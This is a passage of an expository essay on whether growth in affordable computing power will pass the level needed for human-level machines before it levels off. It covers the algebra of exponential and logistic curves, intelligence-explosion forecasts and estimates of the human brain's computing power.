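# Would growth in computing power pass human level before it levels off?

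## The argument that accelerating computing power is enough

The argument from sufficient acceleration concerns whether people will build machines with the abilities of a human mind. It depends on whether the computing power people can afford will exceed what a human mind requires before growth levels off. If it does, human-level machines could come from the ordinary progress of the computer industry, without any machine having to redesign itself or any trend having to last forever.

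Written out as premises, the argument is short:

1. The computing power that people can afford grows exponentially, or it grows logistically.
2. It will pass the requirement for human-level performance before it levels off.
3. Given enough computing power, people will build human-level machines.

It follows that people will build human-level machines. "Human level" can mean only that a machine is at least as intelligent as an average human, as the philosopher David Chalmers defines it in *The Singularity* (2010). He judges intelligence by behaviour, which keeps disputes about machine consciousness out of the argument.

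### The terms

Engineers usually measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) that a machine performs in a second. FLOP without the "/s" counts a total number of operations, such as all the arithmetic in one long calculation. Writers of the 1980s and 1990s more often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, or "ops", operations per second. The units do not convert exactly, but the mismatch is small compared with the differences between estimates in this debate, which are factors of a thousand and more.

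A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period, so its doubling time stays constant. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. Logistic growth follows an S-curve. It starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then levels off. Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the usual reason to expect a ceiling is that growth consumes resources, which run out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) attributes the slowdown to a dampening term that is negligible while the quantity is small and dominant once it is large.

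Moore's law is the best-known case of exponential growth in computing. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out two ambiguities in later uses of the law. The doubling time has varied between one and two years, and Moore's statement was about the number of transistors in a given area, which is not the same as speed. Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

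That quantity, price-performance, suits the argument better than chip density because builders can also gain power by wiring many processors together. The computing power people can afford also depends on their budgets, so it can grow faster than price-performance while spending rises, and it can stall if spending stops rising. Bostrom expected funding for chip research to level off "sooner or later".

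A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. It matters to the argument because it offers a way to turn computing power into a mind without first developing a theory of intelligence.

### What would make each premise false

Premise 1, the claim about growth, fails if affordable computing power stops growing, or shrinks because a war or a depression destroys the industry behind it. It also fails if computing power grows by only a fixed amount each year, but machines could still pass human level eventually, as in Sandberg's "linear takeover", where human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. Acceleration would make this happen sooner. If the requirement is a million times the present level, computing power that doubles every two years reaches it in forty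 years, while computing power that grows each year by an amount equal to the present level takes about a million years.

Premise 2 would be trivially true if computing power grew exponentially forever. If growth follows a logistic curve, the premise is true only if the curve overshoots, meaning that its ceiling is above the computing power required to reach human level. It is false if physics, engineering or money keeps the ceiling low, or if the requirement is very high. The requirement might be that high if thought depended on quantum states inside nerve cells, but Bostrom judged this implausible and set it aside.

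Premise 3 has the most ways to fail. People might have enough computing power but never find the right programs. They might also know how to proceed and choose not to, or a catastrophe might stop them. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and sorts them into disasters, disinclination and active prevention. His own conclusions hold only if there are no defeaters, and premise 3 needs the same qualification. If nobody finds the right programs, whole brain emulation is the natural fallback. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate it, and that an emulation that reproduces human patterns of behaviour would count as AI. Emulating the brain takes more than computing power, since somebody must also scan it and learn how its parts behave.

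The argument needs computing power to reach only a "sufficient" level, which is fixed and finite. It therefore doesn't depend on endless exponential growth, which nobody in this literature seriously expects. Bostrom and Sandberg both observe that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and any exponential curve eventually outgrows that. A limited period of growth may be enough. In 1997 Bostrom trusted Moore's law to hold for about fifteen more years, which on his figures was long enough to pass the lower of his two estimates of the computing power required, though perhaps not the higher.

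Powerful enough hardware may be necessary for human-level machines without being sufficient. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who brought the word "singularity" into this debate, took this view. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent machines before there was hardware as powerful as a brain. But he also expected the software to take many false starts, so that the machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If he was right, computing power must level off well above that of the brain, so that programmers can use the excess to make up for what they lack in skill.

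### Two stronger claims

People often mix this argument with predictions of runaway growth. The oldest of these is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. He argued that a machine able to surpass every human in all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, that machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

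Chalmers breaks the reasoning into three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI of at least human level. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards. The amplification premise is that superintelligence, as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse, will follow soon after that. The argument from sufficient acceleration supports only the equivalence premise, so someone who thinks that Good's feedback loop would die out can still accept all of it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh keeps such claims separate in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he argues against runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence but adds that he is not predicting that AI will fail to become superhuman.

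The speed explosion is a claim about hardware, so it is easier to confuse with the argument here. Chalmers and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, both trace it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and quote a short version published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on AI risk. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because engineers need two years of work to double it, and that human-level AI systems then take over the engineering. After two years their own speed has doubled, so they do the next two years of work in one year, the following round in six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Hutter notes the odd consequence that Moore's law, on this reasoning, implies its own breakdown through acceleration, whereas most people expect a slowdown.

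Chalmers insists that the two explosions are logically independent, since machines could become faster without becoming cleverer in any other respect, or cleverer without becoming faster. He grants that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed or intelligence, but suggests that either process might still continue up to the physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also considers explosions that level off. Both explosions are therefore compatible with a ceiling, as is the argument from sufficient acceleration. They differ from that argument in requiring feedback, in which the output of the process speeds up the process.

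Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, first forecast the cost of hardware from steady exponential growth alone, then added feedback from AI research. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain then cost ten million dollars. Ten thousand such machines, matching his generous estimate of the number of creative computer scientists in the world, would have cost a hundred billion. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, so after forty years the same machines would cost a hundred million dollars. He then made the rate of improvement proportional to the size of the research community, including its artificial members. With spending of ten million dollars a year, his equations reached infinity about eleven years later. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, and settled for a growth factor of at least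 a hundred. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), AI likewise grows exponentially until it reaches the level of its human engineers, and faster than exponentially after that.

In November 1996, an exchange on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, concerned this handover. Yudkowsky had written that a "recursive Moore's Law" was all a singularity needed. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) began his list of complaints with "Computer power does not equal smartness." Another member replied in the same thread that it did not have to, because the scenario started with computers of roughly human intelligence. This defence works, but it makes the speed explosion depend on a conclusion that something else must establish. The argument from sufficient acceleration is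 one attempt to establish it, and Hanson's objection then applies to premise 3.

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure the feedback, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects some of the results. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, a figure that is probably too high. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. It is much less settled how far such gains would speed up the wider economy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus, who put rapid acceleration a century or more away, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2023 gave even odds of explosive growth by 2100. The argument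 from sufficient acceleration does not depend on which forecast is right, because weak feedback would leave the original trend unchanged. Strong feedback would make computing power pass human level sooner if it extended to chipmaking.

### From Moravec to Bostrom

The roboticist Hans Moravec, frustrated with his equipment, made an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), which he first drafted in 1976. He estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing, and he thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. He argued for premise 3 by analogy with aircraft. Flight is very hard for a machine with a poor ratio of power to weight, and inventors learned most of their aerodynamics after they had engines strong enough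 to get clumsy aeroplanes off the ground. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Similarly, faster computers would let researchers try brute-force methods that they could previously only theorise about, and improve the ones that worked.

Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. He held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls the dispute and how his forecast changed. In 1974 he imagined a ten-year project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he was hoping for an effort like the one weapons laboratories put into their supercomputers. In the mid-1980s he gave up on special projects and instead projected when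 the falling cost of computing would make an ordinary machine powerful enough.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) judged the largest supercomputers of the day to be within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's power. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less money. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense once the computers serving as their brains cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s.

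Moravec also offered evidence from the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the computers that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as machines improved. From 1990, the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Bostrom used the same history to explain why AI stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. This history is good evidence that weak hardware can hold AI back, but weaker evidence that strong hardware is enough, because AI also moved in the same years from hand-written rules to programs that learn from examples. Moravec would reply that the additional power made learning practical.

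The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). By Sandberg's account, Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" says that each method of computing grows exponentially until it has used up its potential, and then a new method takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. The successive S-curves add up to one long exponential, or to something steeper, because Kurzweil expects the rate of growth to rise too. His predictions go much further than the three premises. The philosopher Vincent Müller summarises his timetable: supercomputers with human capacity by 2010, the uploading of minds by 2030 and a singularity by 2045.

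Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the "argument from acceleration to singularity". The similar name "argument from sufficient acceleration" has no traceable author. Müller sees "obvious weaknesses" in the way the argument equates intelligence with processing power, though he agrees with Kurzweil that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. His criticism applies most strongly to writers who infer machine intelligence directly from a chart of processor speeds. The three-premise version, instead of equating the two, states the link between processing power and ability as a separate premise that needs its own evidence.

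Bostrom's 1997 paper, published in 1998, comes closest to that version because it treats hardware, software and the step to superintelligence separately. He estimated the brain's processing power, extrapolated hardware towards it, and concluded that machines with enough power would probably exist within the first quarter of the twenty-first century. On software, he guessed that neuroscience might need fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's basic principles. He then gave reasons to expect human-level AI to lead to superintelligence. One of them requires no feedback, because the same artificial mind would run faster if processors kept improving after it reached human level. He called this "weak superintelligence".

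Bostrom was much surer of the hardware than of the rest. In another essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he wrote that the exact figures matter little, since human-level computing power would almost certainly arrive well before 2050. He added, "This leaves the software problem." In a 2008 postscript to the earlier paper, he explained that he had set out a case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability below 50%.

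## What the two growth curves imply about crossing a fixed level

Premises 1 and 2 compare the growth of affordable computing power with a fixed requirement. Simple algebra shows under what conditions a growth curve that levels off still crosses that requirement, and how late. It also shows why nobody can determine the curve's ceiling from its early part.

### The two equations

Let C stand for affordable computing power, H for the requirement and K for the ceiling, all in FLOP/s. Exponential growth obeys the equation

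dC/dt = rC

The left side is the rate at which C changes, and r is the growth rate, so C always grows in proportion to its present size. The solution is

C(t) = C₀e^(rt)

where C₀ is the computing power at the start and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.69/r, and C reaches H after log₂(H/C₀) doublings. A requirement a million times the present level takes about twenty doublings and one a billion times the present level takes about thirty, so a thousandfold error in H shifts the date by only ten doublings.

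Logistic growth has an additional factor:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

While C is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As C approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution is

C(t) = K / (1 + ((K − C₀)/C₀)e^(−rt))

The term with e^(−rt) shrinks towards zero, so C rises towards K without reaching it. A logistic curve that starts below H therefore crosses it only if K is greater than H. The growth rate affects only the date of the crossing. In absolute terms, C grows fastest at K/2, the inflection point, where the curve starts to flatten.

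Growth can be slower than exponential without having a ceiling. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), which deals with counts of cases in epidemics, includes an equation for such growth, dC/dt = rC^p, with p between 0 and 1. This curve eventually passes any level H, but it can take a long time. If p is one half and growth begins at the pace of a two-year doubling, a millionfold increase takes nearly six thousand years, compared with forty for exponential growth.

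### How late a logistic curve crosses

Suppose an exponential curve and a logistic curve share the same early path. If E is the value of the exponential at some moment, the logistic curve at that moment stands at E/(1 + E/K). It reaches H when the exponential has already reached H/(1 − H/K). The exponential has by then overshot H by a factor of 1/(1 − H/K), and the number of doublings in that factor is the delay:

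delay in doubling times = log₂(1/(1 − H/K))

The last two columns below assume a doubling time of two years, and the last also assumes a requirement a million times the present level.

| H/K | Delay in doublings | Delay in years | Total wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 53 |
| 1 or more | never crosses | never crosses | never crosses |

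Computing power crosses the requirement H only if its ceiling K is higher than H. Unless K is close to H, levelling off delays the crossing only slightly, by less than four months if K is ten times H. Someone who objects that growth must level off therefore needs a reason to think that it will do so below H.

The exact delays depend on how the curve bends. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of S-curves (also called sigmoids) fits one general equation, in which a damping factor falls from 1 to 0 as the quantity rises from nothing to its ceiling. In the logistic case, the factor falls steadily from the start. In another example, it stays at 1 up to half the ceiling and then declines. Growth is exponential up to that point, so C crosses any requirement below half the ceiling with no delay. It crosses a requirement at 90% of the ceiling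 about 0.7 doublings late, compared with 3.3 in the logistic case.

### When the exponent levels off

A slowdown can delay the crossing even when the ceiling is far above H. If computing power C is written as C₀ × 10^x, then x rises by the same amount every year under exponential growth, and by nearly the same amount under logistic growth until C comes close to K. But if x itself followed an S-curve, the growth rate would fall long before C came near its ceiling.

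Suppose computing power is C = 10^x, and x follows a logistic curve from 0 to 20 with a growth rate s of 0.1 a year. At the midpoint, where x is 10, x gains 0.5 a year, so computing power grows tenfold every two years. If that peak pace continued, x would go from 10 to 18 in 16 years, but on the S-curve it takes about 22. The delay is six years even though C is then at only 1% of its ceiling. If C itself followed a logistic curve with the same peak pace, it would reach that level only about three days late. The delay grows quickly towards the top. Going from the midpoint to x = 19 takes 29 years instead of 18 years, and going to x = 19.8 takes 46 years instead of about 20 years.

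This kind of slowdown is easier to notice. By the time x reaches 18, a tenfold increase takes more than five years, so observers have ample warning as the doubling time lengthens.

Exponential growth can slow when progress has several sources. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, consider a quantity that is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first every component grows, and the product rises exponentially. Each time a component levels off, the growth rate drops, and after the last one levels off the product is flat. Kurzweil's succession of computing methods avoids this leveling off only as long as new methods keep arriving.

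Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown could delay AI progress. They measured progress with the "time horizon" devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power spent on research and training, so if computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They then applied OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. In the model, this delays AI systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. If the systems must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More distant levels are delayed more because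 more of the growth needed to reach them happens during the slowdown.

When Whitfill and colleagues also allowed for diminishing returns to computing power, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Their model excludes a software-only explosion, in which AI speeds up research without more computing power. It also starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months. A year later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the model's dates are probably too late, though the mechanism does not depend on them.

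### Growth faster than exponential

Toby Ord of Oxford University examines the opposite case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures AI capability, r = 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher r gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Growth at a rate proportional to A × log A falls between the two. It produces a double exponential, whose doubling time keeps shrinking but whose value is finite on every date.

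On all of these curves, computing power crosses human level only if its ceiling, K, exceeds the requirement, H. When Ord adds the kind of damping term used in the logistic equation, even a hyperbola flattens out. He expects a hyperbola to stop fitting the facts sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level. Faster growth would therefore bring the crossing forward if the ceiling is above the requirement, but otherwise computing power would only reach its ceiling sooner.

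Ord also identifies a limit on speed. AI can improve AI only in rounds, and he calls the time each round takes the generation time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so capability can't grow to infinity by a fixed date. If each round also improves capability by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. He sketches a plausible sequence in which growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human researchers, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, becomes a faster exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off in a logistic plateau.

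The minimum is probably much longer for hardware than for software. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. AI systems can redesign some of the software around a model in seconds. An explosion confined to software could therefore leave the curve for C almost unchanged, at least at first.

The shape of a growth curve can also depend on the unit of measurement. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player. Changing the scale doesn't change when the crossing happens, because if C passes H, the logarithm of C passes the logarithm of H at the same moment. FLOP/s is a natural scale for computing power, but intelligence has no agreed equivalent, so descriptions of its growth as exponential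 or logistic are harder to interpret.

### Why early growth hides the ceiling

The algebra behind the delay formula also shows why a ceiling is hard to detect in advance. A logistic curve lies below the exponential with the same early path by exactly the fraction C/K. At 1% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is therefore 1% lower and its growth rate has fallen by 1%, which lengthens a two-year doubling time by about a week. Almost any historical record of computer performance is too rough to show such a change, even though the inflection point is only 6.6 doubling times away, or about thirteen years.

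Research in other fields has also found it difficult to estimate the ceiling of a growth curve. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that the ceiling of a logistic curve is "non-identifiable" from early data, meaning that very different ceilings fit about equally well. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), even measurements from both the early and middle parts of the curve left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

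Sandberg and colleagues explain why more data need not solve the problem. Three perfect measurements would determine the curve if it were known to be exactly logistic, but real measurements contain errors and the process may not be logistic. In their example of a curve that stays exponential up to half its ceiling, even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point are compatible with every higher ceiling. Early data help estimate the growth rate but are almost useless for estimating the ceiling, and this reverses after the inflection point.

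They also tested whether knowing the growth rate helps in estimating the ceiling. They drew five noisy measurements from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at about a quarter of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they fixed it at its true value. This test makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value.

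In practice, fitted ceilings tend to be too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates drift towards a ceiling of twice the current level, with the inflection point close to the present. They recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to think damping sets in strongly from the start. Their examples include decades of premature forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections. Reported cases had reached at least ten times that number by September 2021.

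In a recent example from AI, Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons in February 2026 and placed the inflection point in June 2025. The curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because their procedure minimised this error while METR had fitted the logarithms of the time horizons. They offered the plateau as a plausible alternative and said that data alone could not rule out either curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly explains that METR did not fit a logistic curve because small differences in early data can yield "wildly different asymptotes".

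The plateau did not come. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. The newer estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours. But by November, Kinniment and colleagues were measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These measurements also count against a second model from Ge and colleagues, which multiplied two S-curves and agreed with METR's exponential only until about July 2026.

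Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this forecast first among premature predictions of a plateau, ahead of repeated official projections that the growth of solar power would stop. The essay also describes a real ceiling in the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h, partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. An engineer and an economist who understood the engines and the budgets could have predicted that ceiling better than someone fitting a curve.

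Decades of exponential growth cannot establish premise 2 if the requirement is still far above the present level, just as a fitted S-curve cannot refute it. If measurements show that the doubling time has lengthened by no more than a tenth, a logistic curve must still be below about a tenth of its ceiling, which leaves room for roughly another tenfold increase. Showing in the same way that the ceiling is a million times the present level would require measuring the growth rate to one part in a million.

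### The coincidence argument

If nobody can read the ceiling off the curve, an estimate of it has to come from another source or from an explicit guess. Suppose, for illustration, that H is 10^22 FLOP/s and that someone knows only that K lies between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP/s, and considers every factor of ten in that range equally likely. Four of the six factors of ten lie above H, so the probability of overshoot is two thirds. The probability that K is above H but within a factor of two of it is only about 5%.

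Computing power never reaches the requirement in 33% of cases, reaches it more than one doubling time late in 5%, and reaches it nearly on schedule in 62%. Long delays are rare because they occur only when the ceiling is just above the requirement, and the two could differ by many factors of ten.

The 5% depends only on the width of the range, but the two thirds also depends on where H falls, so it is less robust. If the range ran from 10^20 to 10^23, the 5% would double to 10%. If the range stayed the same but H were 10^25, the probability of overshoot would drop to one sixth. If H were equally likely to lie anywhere in the same six factors of ten, independently of K, the probability of overshoot would be one half, and the chance of a ceiling just above H would stay at about 5%.

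The even spread over factors of ten is a substantial assumption. Sandberg and colleagues mention another for a ceiling about which nothing is known, a Pareto distribution with its median at twice the current level. Under this assumption, the chance that the ceiling exceeds a given level is inversely proportional to that level, so a requirement a million times the present level has one chance in a million of being met. Even if the ceiling exceeded H, it would be within a factor of two of H half the time, so the coincidence argument would fail. However, they report that real ceilings are often far higher than twice the current level.

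A Pareto distribution over time gives a much higher chance of crossing the level. Astral Codex Ten proposes "Lindy's law" for trends that nobody understands, under which a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Taking 2019 as the start of the current trend in AI, the essay gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. By the same rule, after sixty years of exponential growth, computing would have a 60% chance of growing that way for another forty, which is long enough for a millionfold increase if it doubles every two years. Equal periods of exponential growth multiply C by equal factors, so a distribution based on ignorance about how long the growth will last is much closer to an even spread over factors of ten than the Pareto distribution over levels is.

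All these calculations also treat the ceiling and the requirement as unrelated, but they may be related. If buyers lost interest in more powerful computers once machines could do most human work, ceilings just above H would be more common than an even spread implies. If getting close to human level attracted more investment instead, ceilings just below H would be less common.

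## Estimates of the computing power of a human brain

Whether a growth curve crosses the requirement H depends on the size of H, which nobody can measure directly. Estimates of the computing power that would match a human brain differ by more than a factor of a trillion. Some writers count the brain's parts and estimate the computing power needed to imitate each one. Others start with the computing power needed to do the work of a small piece of the brain, which computers can already do, and scale it up to the whole brain.

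### Counting the brain's parts

A human brain contains about 10^11 nerve cells, or neurons, connected by between 10^14 and 10^15 junctions called synapses. Each neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through synapses to thousands of others. A spike that arrives at a synapse slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, which fires a spike if its voltage passes a threshold. Synapses change in strength with use, which is probably how the brain stores much of what it learns.

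Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated what a computer would need in order to run a copy of one particular brain. Their work grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007, where a participant named John Fiala proposed a scale of levels of detail. In their version, level 1 treats the brain as a set of large modules and level 11 follows quantum interactions among its molecules. For each level they estimated how many entities a model must keep track of, how many operations it takes to update one of them, and how many updates a second the model needs:

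FLOP/s = entities × operations per update × updates per second

At level 4, each neuron is a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. Most of the computation is in the 10^15 connections. Each needs 10 operations per update and is updated a thousand times a second, which comes to 10^19 FLOP/s in total. Sandberg and Bostrom's table gives 10^18. The tenfold difference is too large to be rounding, and they do not explain it. Later writers have repeated the printed figure, and the dates for level 4 are based on it.

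Level 5 adds the electrical behaviour inside each neuron. The voltage in a long, branching cell varies from place to place, so modellers divide the cell into compartments and compute the currents in each. With 10^15 compartments, each needing a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates a second, the demand is 10^22 FLOP/s. This figure is also imprecise, because the table gives the thousand operations as the number per millisecond, which spans ten updates. On that reading, the demand would be 10^21 FLOP/s.

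Level 6 adds metabolism. The model tracks the concentrations of about a hundred substances in each of 10^16 compartments, for a total of 10^18 quantities, and requires 10^25 FLOP/s.

The extremes are much further apart. Level 3 replaces individual neurons with the average activity of 10^8 groups of them and needs 10^15 FLOP/s. Level 10 tracks the position and velocity of 10^25 molecules through 10^15 steps a second and needs 10^43 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom put question marks against levels 1, 2 and 11. The coarse levels are difficult because a programmer must know what a whole brain region computes to replace it with a module, while the fine levels use well-understood physics but require an enormous amount of arithmetic.

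### How much detail is enough

A coarse model can work only if the finer details have no separate influence on what happens at the coarser scale, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, so anyone can reproduce a program's results by copying its logic and ignoring the currents in the chip. In turbulent water, the small scales do affect the large-scale flow, so predicting that flow requires simulating them as well. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level between atoms and whole regions, and say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if it doesn't.

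Sandberg and Bostrom also polled the workshop informally. The consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would suffice. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. Fiala argued that it takes at least level 4 to capture what distinguishes one brain from another. The thirteen people thanked as participants include Robin Hanson and Toby Ord, and all were interested enough in brain emulation to spend two days on it. Their consensus is a reasonable place to start, but it is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general would say.

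The question was still open seventeen years later. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe hardware requirements as "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from the 2008 work, which corresponds to levels 3 to 9. They expect that only experiments will narrow this range, and recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, in which researchers can record both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that such data could settle the question if researchers built the most detailed model possible, then simplified it to see how far it can depart from the original before its behaviour changes.

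### When a million dollars would buy enough

Sandberg and Bostrom turned these demands into dates by extrapolating price-performance on the assumption that Moore's law would continue unchanged. They used two trends, one for ordinary commodity computers and one for supercomputers. The formula for commodity computers is

FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^6 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

where t is the year. The 5.6 is a decade time, the number of years in which a quantity grows tenfold, and it refers to growth in MIPS. The factor 0.88 allows for FLOP/s having grown a little more slowly than MIPS, and lengthens the decade time to about 6.4 years. A million dollars therefore bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2007. Level 4 needs 430,000 times as much, which takes nearly 36 years and gives 2042, the date in the table. The other dates for commodity computers also come out right.

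For supercomputers, the formula is

FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^6 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

The calculation starts from Roadrunner, a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that delivered about 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100 million. A million dollars in 2008 therefore bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. Level 4 requires 100,000 times as much. At 3.7 years per tenfold increase, a million dollars would buy that in 2026, but the table gives 2019.

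Every date in that column is correct for a machine costing $100 million, although the column is headed $1 million. This is clearest in the entry for level 3, which gives the date as 2008 and cites Roadrunner in a footnote. The correct dates for a $1 million machine are about seven years later.

| Level | Model | FLOP/s | Commodity, $1 million | Supercomputer, as printed | Supercomputer, corrected to $1 million |
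|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | Electrical compartments | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | Metabolism | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 9 | Distribution of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a widely used collection of estimates, repeats the printed dates with the million-dollar label. The error also affects a note under the original table, which gives 11.1 years as the amount to subtract for a "Manhattan project" costing a billion dollars. That is the right interval between a million dollars and a billion, but subtracting it from the printed date for level 4 gives 2008, while the formula gives 2015.

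If level 4 needs 10^19 FLOP/s, as its own factors imply, the million-dollar date moves again, to 2030 on the supercomputer trend and 2049 on the commodity trend. The trends are less certain than these corrections. Sandberg and Bostrom put the commodity decade time between 3.5 and 8.7 years, so the 2042 date could fall anywhere from 2029 to 2062. They also warned that the supercomputer formula could be wrong by at least a factor of ten in any year.

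Their own rough conclusion was that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. The corrected supercomputer date of 2041 still fits that conclusion, but the commodity date of 2068 was always too late for it. Emulations of simpler brains should come earlier. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so on their figures a mouse emulation at the same level should be affordable 11 or 19 years sooner, depending on the trend.

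### Estimates from what the brain does

Moravec avoided the question of detail by asking what a piece of the brain accomplishes. He chose the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye that processes images before they travel down the optic nerve. The retina detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do, and he estimated that these programs would need about 10^9 calculations a second to match it. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave about 10^14 calculations a second.

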